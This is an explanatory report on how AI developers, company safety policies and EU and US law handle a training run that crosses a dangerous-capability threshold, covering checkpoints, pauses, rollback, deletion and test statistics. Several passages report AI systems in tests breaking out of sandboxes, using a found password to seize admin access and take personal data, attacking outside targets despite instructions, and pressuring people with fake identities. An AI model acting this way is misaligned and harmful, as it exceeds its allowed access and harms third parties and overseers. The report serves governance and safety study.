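# What to do when an AI training run crosses a capability threshold: pause, resume, roll back or delete

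## What a training run leaves behind when it stops

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Many of these companies have set a capability threshold in advance, meaning a level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. A model can reach a threshold during training, long before it is ready for release. The developer then has to decide whether to stop training, whether and when to resume, and what to do with the existing copies of the model.

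A crossing is a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that nobody can rule this out. In 2025, for example, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

### How training makes a model

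A model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, a program has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming and science, because all of these help it predict text.

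Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. An automatic check or a second model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used, and less to model size alone. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold late in a run, and the same pretrained weights can lead to models of quite different ability. Test results also depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do.

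A set of weights is a file, and anyone who has it and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent. Because the model learned from examples, an engineer can't remove its dangerous abilities by deleting a line of code.

### Checkpoints and training state

Large training runs often fail. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. Developers therefore save copies of a run, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. By the time a run crosses a capability threshold, a developer may have dozens of checkpoints, all made for reasons unrelated to safety. They may also be stored in several places. The system Han and colleagues built keeps recent changes in the memory of the working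 machine and its neighbour, and full copies in remote storage.

To be of use for a restart, a checkpoint has to hold the whole training state, which is much more than the weights. Most of the extra bulk belongs to the optimiser, the program that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Large runs mostly use an optimiser called Adam or a close relative of it. Adam works from the gradient, a number for each weight that gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v), and computes:

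new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The learning rate sets the general size of the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging smooths noise between batches, and dividing by √v gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients have been large. Without the saved averages, the optimiser restarts with no history of earlier gradients. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMTailor* that training then resumes with large spikes or noisy updates.

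The training state also holds a second copy of the weights. Chips calculate fastest with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, but these are not precise enough to record very small changes. The optimiser therefore keeps a master copy in 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, and updates that copy.

This example uses an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and the byte counts that Han and colleagues give for ordinary training with Adam.

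| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of its square | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full training state | 14 | 14 TB |

The rest of a full checkpoint consists of small files that record the step number, the learning rate and the position in the data, and they add almost nothing to its size. At 14 TB each, forty full checkpoints take up 560 TB.

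Other sources agree with this total of 14 bytes per parameter after adjusting for what they count. Sun and colleagues put a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the 16-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019) gives 16 bytes for a model in the middle of training, because the chips must then also hold the gradient.

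The 14 bytes are a convention, and engineers can use fewer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's averages in 16 bits, which would shrink the imaginary model's state to 10 TB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports checkpoints less than half the usual size.

The 2 TB of weights are the main security concern in a 14 TB checkpoint. Sun and colleagues note that training systems usually save the optimiser state in many pieces, one per chip, but save the weights as a single file so that the model is ready for use at any time. A thief needs only that file to run the model or train it further. Forty checkpoints contain forty such files, and the models in the last few may be almost as capable as the final one. A developer who keeps the weights and discards the other 12 TB keeps nearly all of the danger and can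 no longer continue the run exactly where it stopped.

Besides checkpoints, a training run can leave behind derivative models, which are trained further from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. Developers routinely make them during a run. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites the "helpful only" versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which existed alongside the standard model during training and lacked its safeguards. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology procedures. A derivative trained only on outputs is harder to trace because it need not share any weights with the original, but it may still have learned the ability that caused concern.

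### Why thresholds measure ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical capability threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. A model can reach the level before any attack has taken place. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, contain capability thresholds.

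The reason for measuring ability is the kind of harm it could cause. OpenAI tracks an ability this way only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. There are no past accidents to learn from when a harm is new, and little can be corrected after the first case if it can't be remedied. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that significant safeguards may therefore be necessary against harms that have never happened.

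A developer that sets a threshold on ability chooses to act early, so some of its pauses will guard against harms that would never have happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Acting early seems justified for the narrow class of harms that meet OpenAI's criteria. The case for it is much weaker for lesser harms, where a developer can learn from mistakes, and it does not settle how high the threshold should be.

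A government could limit the computing power that goes into a model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no specific levels.

### Three routes to harm before release

A model can do damage before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) identifies three ways: somebody steals the weights, people with legitimate access misuse the model, or the model takes actions nobody authorised.

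A developer loses all control over a stolen model. The thief can train away its refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor its use. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an unreleased model is easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and think it may be harder. But the unreleased model is more valuable, because it is often more capable than anything on the market.

Insiders can misuse a new model because staff work with it well before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues worry that employees or contractors might use such a model for an attack, perhaps with outside help, and versions without safeguards make this easier.

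Unauthorised action during training or testing was mostly a forecast when METR wrote in January 2025, but by late 2026 there were actual cases. During safety tests, four Anthropic models reached real computer systems outside the test environment after a testing partner wrongly left an internet connection open. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes one of these episodes, based on the company's filing. An early version of a model, working on a task that had no solution, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings there and obtained someone's personal data. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

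The intrusion in the Anthropic case required a human error, and the account of it comes from the developer. But once that error was made, persistence at an impossible task was enough to cause the intrusion, and no customer was involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, went further. He is quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) as saying that release to the public "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He is right about unauthorised action and theft, but the claim goes too far for misuse, because release still multiplies the number of people who can attempt it.

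Stopping a run closes two of the three routes while the model stays off, because a model that isn't running takes no actions and nobody can misuse it. The third route, theft, remains open for as long as the weights exist, which is why METR calls training much less reversible than deployment or internal use.

Before a training run begins, there are no weights to steal. In late 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A developer that learns of a threshold crossing in the middle of a run can no longer make these improvements before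 the weights exist.

### Five options, and how they combine

Five courses remain open to it.

- To freeze a model is to stop all training and use of it while keeping its weights under restricted access.
- To resume is to continue the run from its saved training state once the safeguards are good enough for the ability found.
- To roll back is to return to an earlier checkpoint and abandon the training done since.
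- To change the recipe is to alter the data, tasks, rewards or settings that determine what further training teaches the model.
- To delete is to destroy every copy of the weights, so that nobody can run the model or train it again.

A developer will nearly always need more than one of these. Suppose that the imaginary trillion-parameter model passed its tests at checkpoint 30, but tests at checkpoint 40 show that it has crossed the threshold. Rolling back to checkpoint 30 changes only the file from which training will continue. Checkpoint 40 is still in storage, as capable as before. So are checkpoints 31 to 39, which nobody has tested and any of which may be over the threshold. Together the ten later checkpoints take up 140 TB, and each contains a complete 2 TB set of weights. The developer still has to freeze or delete all ten, along with any derivative models that teams have trained from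 them.

If the developer rolls back to checkpoint 30 and continues training with the same recipe, the model will probably reach much the same ability again, so the developer must either change the recipe or have better safeguards in place by then. Deletion limits later choices most. Once the training state of checkpoint 40 is gone, the developer can reach that point again only by repeating the training from an earlier copy. A freeze keeps all the other options open, but the stored checkpoint could be stolen for as long as the freeze lasts.

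## What developers' policies and the law require after a crossing

Developers themselves wrote most of the rules that apply after a crossing. Each large company publishes a safety policy with its capability thresholds and the steps it promises to take when a model reaches one. Laws in the European Union and some US states add duties. These documents mainly cover product releases. Several also include a promise to halt training, and one included a promise to delete weights, but none requires a developer to roll a model back.

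### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, contains the fullest sequence of steps. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, with ASL-2 as the default. The next level, ASL-3, had a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the weights.

Anthropic promised a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed one, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. The company aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. If it could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed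 it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made that judgement. If the model was only just below the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

For a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet ready, the policy set out this sequence:

1. The chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place. Anthropic's example for security was to store the weights in an isolated network with no other purpose. The two had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.
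2. If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would impose stronger restrictions. It would withdraw a released model and replace it with one below the threshold. Where the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Meanwhile, Anthropic would not train other models of comparable or greater ability. It would compare any model in pretraining with the one that had crossed, and pause the run if the newcomer drew level in effective compute. The pause would last until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient.

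Anthropic promised deletion in one short sentence, "we will delete model weights". It did not specify which checkpoints it meant, whether backups and derivative models were included, or who would confirm the deletion, and the only deadline was to act "promptly". It also expected to need the stronger restrictions rarely, because interim protections were available. A company that can move weights to an isolated network will rarely have to delete them, so the clause mainly gave Anthropic a reason to have that network ready.

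In a footnote to the third step, Anthropic considered the Security Standard alone sufficient to continue training, whether or not it had met the Deployment Standard. This makes sense if theft is the main danger during training, but it gives little protection against a model that takes unauthorised actions during a run, as happened at several companies in 2026. Only the thresholds for automated AI research required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

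The standard did not require protection against theft by state-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic. Version 2.2 also stopped covering insiders who have lasting access to the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic explained that models at this level did not warrant protection against such people. A run could therefore resume without the weights being protected against some of the most capable thieves.

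Outside checking was limited. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission a third-party review of procedure about once a year. The review expressly excluded "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a report had reached the board but had no mandate to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What changed in February 2026

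According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses.

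Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the section containing the interim measures, the deletion clause and the pause in pretraining. It replaced that section with industry-wide recommendations, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular Risk Reports. It also has rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic lists three further revisions, dated 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) followed on 8 July with the same main sections.

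Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One of its executives told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member wrote that the company was moving away from binding itself in advance.

The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop the others. But a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when pausing would hurt the company most, and a promise that applies only when the company has a significant lead does not cover that case. The external reviews improve on the procedural check of 2025 because reviewers can examine Anthropic's reasoning about risk, but they do not replace a commitment to stop.

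The 2025 text also left Anthropic some leeway. In a footnote, the company reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have had to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

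Anthropic nonetheless slowed down in late 2026. It delayed the pretraining of its next model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. He considers a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no threshold, test or deadline for reaching that conclusion.

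### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development but most other safeguards only before deployment. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical rule is meant to address harm that could occur before release.

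The framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical in any of these areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring that the safeguards also "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. But the framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the similar criticism that the sections on safeguards name no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

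At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, but company leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Outside experts may test the model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and a suitable tester is available. The framework has a fast track for urgent cases but sets no time limit for it.

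OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, which is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements only if another company has actually developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

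The halt clause soon became relevant. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that between those dates many tasks involving Astra were on hold, but some training and evaluation continued under new security rules.

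The framework's wording leaves it unclear whether this complied with the instruction to halt, which is a serious weakness in a rule about when to stop. OpenAI can argue that it had not yet confirmed the crossing and that it had written stricter safeguards for the work that continued. A strict reader can answer that the framework also calls for extra safeguards for models *forecast* to reach Critical, and that OpenAI had not yet published the update it expected to make first. Despite this ambiguity, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites the framework as requiring the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

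### The revision OpenAI promised

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. No revised framework was publicly known as of early December 2026.

OpenAI has instead described new working rules in separate posts. Under one rule, in the August post, automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies to what a model does during a run, so a good test score alone would not trigger it.

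OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, with oversight from the board committee. These rules are more specific about training than the 2025 framework. But OpenAI can change a working practice more quietly than a published framework, and the posts leave open what happens to a model that fails its review.

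### Five other developers

METR's comparison of company policies collects their clauses on halting, which differ widely. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* has one of the clearest, which amounts to a freeze. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta cannot reduce that risk, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. It also protects the model against theft, but only as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which allows an exception for cost.

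In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from 2025, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The pause lasts until methods of reducing the risk are adequate. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is more tentative. A model that sets off an early warning leads to a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or further development.

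Amazon's 2025 framework commits the company not to deploy a model that has crossed a critical threshold unless suitable safeguards are in place, but it contains no comparable promise about training. Under xAI's August 2025 policy, the company would temporarily shut down a system in an emergency if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This provision could stop a model in use, but a test result during training would not be enough to trigger it.

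All five companies leave the decision to their own staff. None of the clauses sets a deadline or covers the checkpoints that a stopped run leaves in storage.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The amount of computation triggers these duties, so they can apply well before a test shows any dangerous ability.

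The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter comes closer than any other legal text to a rule for what to do after a crossing. A developer that signs may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. The listed safeguards include filtering the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests, both of which change how the model is trained.

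The developer defines "acceptable" in a framework that it submits to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in another way that it does.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

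These powers govern whether a model is available on the market, and a withdrawn model still exists on the developer's servers. The Commission might try to apply its power to request risk-reducing measures to a training run. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which would give the developer a strong argument against such a request. The Act contains no express power to order a rollback or the deletion of weights.

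### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses one extensively internally. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself count as such an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework.

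SB 53 could therefore make a voluntary promise to halt enforceable, provided the promise is in the document the law covers. For OpenAI, that document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework's top tier for cyber offence describes the same ability as the Critical threshold, almost word for word, but does not commit OpenAI to stop training. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies, but does not state, that a model above the risk limit should not get that approval.

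OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53 gives companies an incentive to leave out specific promises, because they face penalties for breaking a promise but none for omitting it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI moved the halt clause to avoid liability. The legal document is broader in one respect, since it covers incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

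New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Lehane groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws and encourages other states to converge on the safeguards they share.

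In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely, including any training in progress and the derivative models under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Whether anyone in the US can order a stop

No US federal statute lets an agency halt a training run because of the model's abilities. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying advanced systems that had not gone through a federal testing programme. This power would be stronger than any state's, but it too would take effect at deployment. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

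Courts can order a company to stop unlawful conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on wrongly obtained personal data. But no US law forbids a company from possessing a model with a dangerous ability, so anyone seeking an order against a training run would need another ground, such as harm the model had already caused.

Both leading developers now want binding rules. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without people), and pacing of the most advanced models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi reads this list as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules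 based on what a model can do, and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have outlined how a shared limit might work. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. The levels would be set using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing.

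This way, the proof would come before the crossing, while the developer can still stop the run below the limit. Perplexity is a questionable measure, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

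The Commission can currently have a model taken off the European market, and California can penalise a company that breaks its own promise. No law covered here expressly empowers an authority to stop a training run, or to order a rollback or deletion, because of what a model can do. The table lists the commitments and powers in the main documents for each of the five options. A dash means that the document contains no clear commitment or power.

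| Document | Freeze or halt | Resume | Roll back | Change the recipe | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Pause training of comparable models | When ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | – | – | If Anthropic cannot secure the weights |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 onwards (2026) | No pause promised without a significant lead | – | – | – | Earlier clause removed |
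| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Halt development at Critical | When OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | – | Data filtering and unlearning, as examples for High models | – |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No deployment above acceptable risk | If the remaining risk is acceptable | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Possible hold on development | When safeguards are adequate | – | – | – |
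| Meta (2025) | Stop development and restrict access | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft (2025) | Pause development and deployment | When methods of reducing the risk catch up | – | – | – |
| Amazon (2025) | No deployment without safeguards | – | – | – | – |
| xAI (2025) | Temporary shutdown in an emergency | When a more targeted response is ready | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No further development while risk is unacceptable | After a new assessment finds the risk acceptable | – | Data filtering and safety training, as examples | – |
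| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market | – | – | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| New York's RAISE Act | – | – | – | – | – |

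## Stopping the run and confirming the result

A policy that tells a developer to halt leaves most of the practical work open. Engineers have to stop the run without losing it, keep the model out of reach, and find out whether the test result that caused the alarm was right. A sensible order is:

1. Halt the run at a saved checkpoint. If the model has only scored highly on a test, engineers can save the full training state and then stop. If it is attacking something, they should stop at once and give up the work since the last save. The halt also has to cover other copies in use, including derivative models.
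2. Preserve the training state and the logs. This means switching off any automatic clean-up of old checkpoints, and keeping the test settings and a full record of what the model did.
3. Restrict access to the weights, logs and test results to a short list of people.
4. Retest the model in an isolated environment, with stronger elicitation.
5. Test the earlier checkpoints in the same way, to find out where the crossing happened.
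6. Record who decided what, when, and on what evidence.

Logs made it possible for OpenAI to test its new monitoring system against the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the models had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved its monitoring.

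The imaginary model passed its tests at checkpoint 30 and was over the threshold at checkpoint 40. For the fifth step, the developer can test checkpoint 35 first, then move halfway back if it is over the threshold or halfway forward if it is not, and repeat. Four tests are enough to find the first checkpoint over the threshold if ability rises steadily and every result is correct. Neither is certain near the threshold, so it is safer to test the neighbouring checkpoints as well. Checkpoint 30 also needs a new test, because it passed with weaker elicitation than the testers now use.

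The written record matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the decision depends on someone's judgement. It should include a decision rule set before the retest. Otherwise a developer can repeat a borderline test until it gets the result it wants.

### Why containment comes before retesting

Stronger elicitation makes a test more dangerous. Testers may remove the model's refusals, give it better tools and let it work for longer, as an attacker would. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity test.

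The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since studied how readily a model strays outside such a test. It tested OpenAI's Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet off limits, it still did so in 2 of 500. At that rate, about four runs in a 1,000-run retest would include an attack, so cutting the connection is necessary even with explicit instructions.

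Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and it may behave better on real systems. But AISI based the exercise on attacks that models had made on real open-source projects. According to a news article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website, AISI has also reported that Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

Test results can be dangerous too. Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them, and OpenAI withheld the product names because some systems might still be vulnerable. The transcripts contain instructions for those attacks, so they need protection much as the weights do.

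A model tested without internet access may score lower because it lacks information and tools that a real attacker would have. OpenAI ran one of its main hacking tests entirely offline, but allowed web access in another, where experts supervised the model. Secure environments also take time to build. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into them first, while much other work waited. If a developer left its capability tests until last, it would have no safe way in the meantime to confirm that a model had crossed the threshold.

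### How much a test score can settle

Suppose that a developer sets the threshold at success on 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and the model solves 11 of 20. Its score of 55% is just over the threshold. But another 20 tasks of the same kind might have produced a score of 9 or 13. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that are consistent with the score. OpenAI uses one type, the 95% Wilson interval, for some of its results on Astra:

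(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved (0.55), n is the number of tasks (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.54 ± 0.20, or about 34% to 74%, so the model could be well below or well above the threshold.

Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly. If the model solves 110 of 200, the interval runs from 48% to 62% and still includes the 50% threshold. At that 55% success rate, the developer would need nearly 400 tasks to push the lower end above 50%. Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller, and one of OpenAI's new hacking tests has 22 tasks.

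When the interval around a result includes the threshold, a developer can follow one of two rules. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless the whole interval lies below it. Under the other rule, it accepts that the model "meets" the threshold only once the whole interval lies above it.

| Tasks solved | 95% Wilson interval | Acting on "cannot rule out" | Waiting for "meets the threshold" |
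|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | Continue | Continue |
| 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | Stop | Continue |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | Stop | Stop |

On a test of 20 tasks, the two rules lead to opposite decisions for every score from 6 to 14. If a model would solve 40% of all such tasks, which is safely under the threshold, a developer that acts on "cannot rule out" will still stop the run about 87% of the time. If the model would solve 60%, a developer that waits for "meets the threshold" will miss the crossing and let the run continue about 87% of the time. With 200 tasks, the rates of false alarms and missed crossings both fall to about 17%.

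A false alarm wastes time and computing power, and the developer may lose a lead over competitors. A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model running under safeguards meant for a weaker one, and if somebody steals the weights in the meantime, the developer can't get them back. Acting on "cannot rule out" also gives a developer a reason to build larger and better tests, since these reduce false alarms, while waiting for "meets the threshold" rewards small, weak tests, which seldom produce clear proof.

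Both considerations favour taking reversible steps, such as halting the run and restricting access, when the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. There is a stronger case for waiting before deleting anything.

### How tests miss a crossing

The interval covers only the chance involved in which tasks were in the test. It is calculated as if the test brought out everything the model can do. If the test didn't, the shortfall is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

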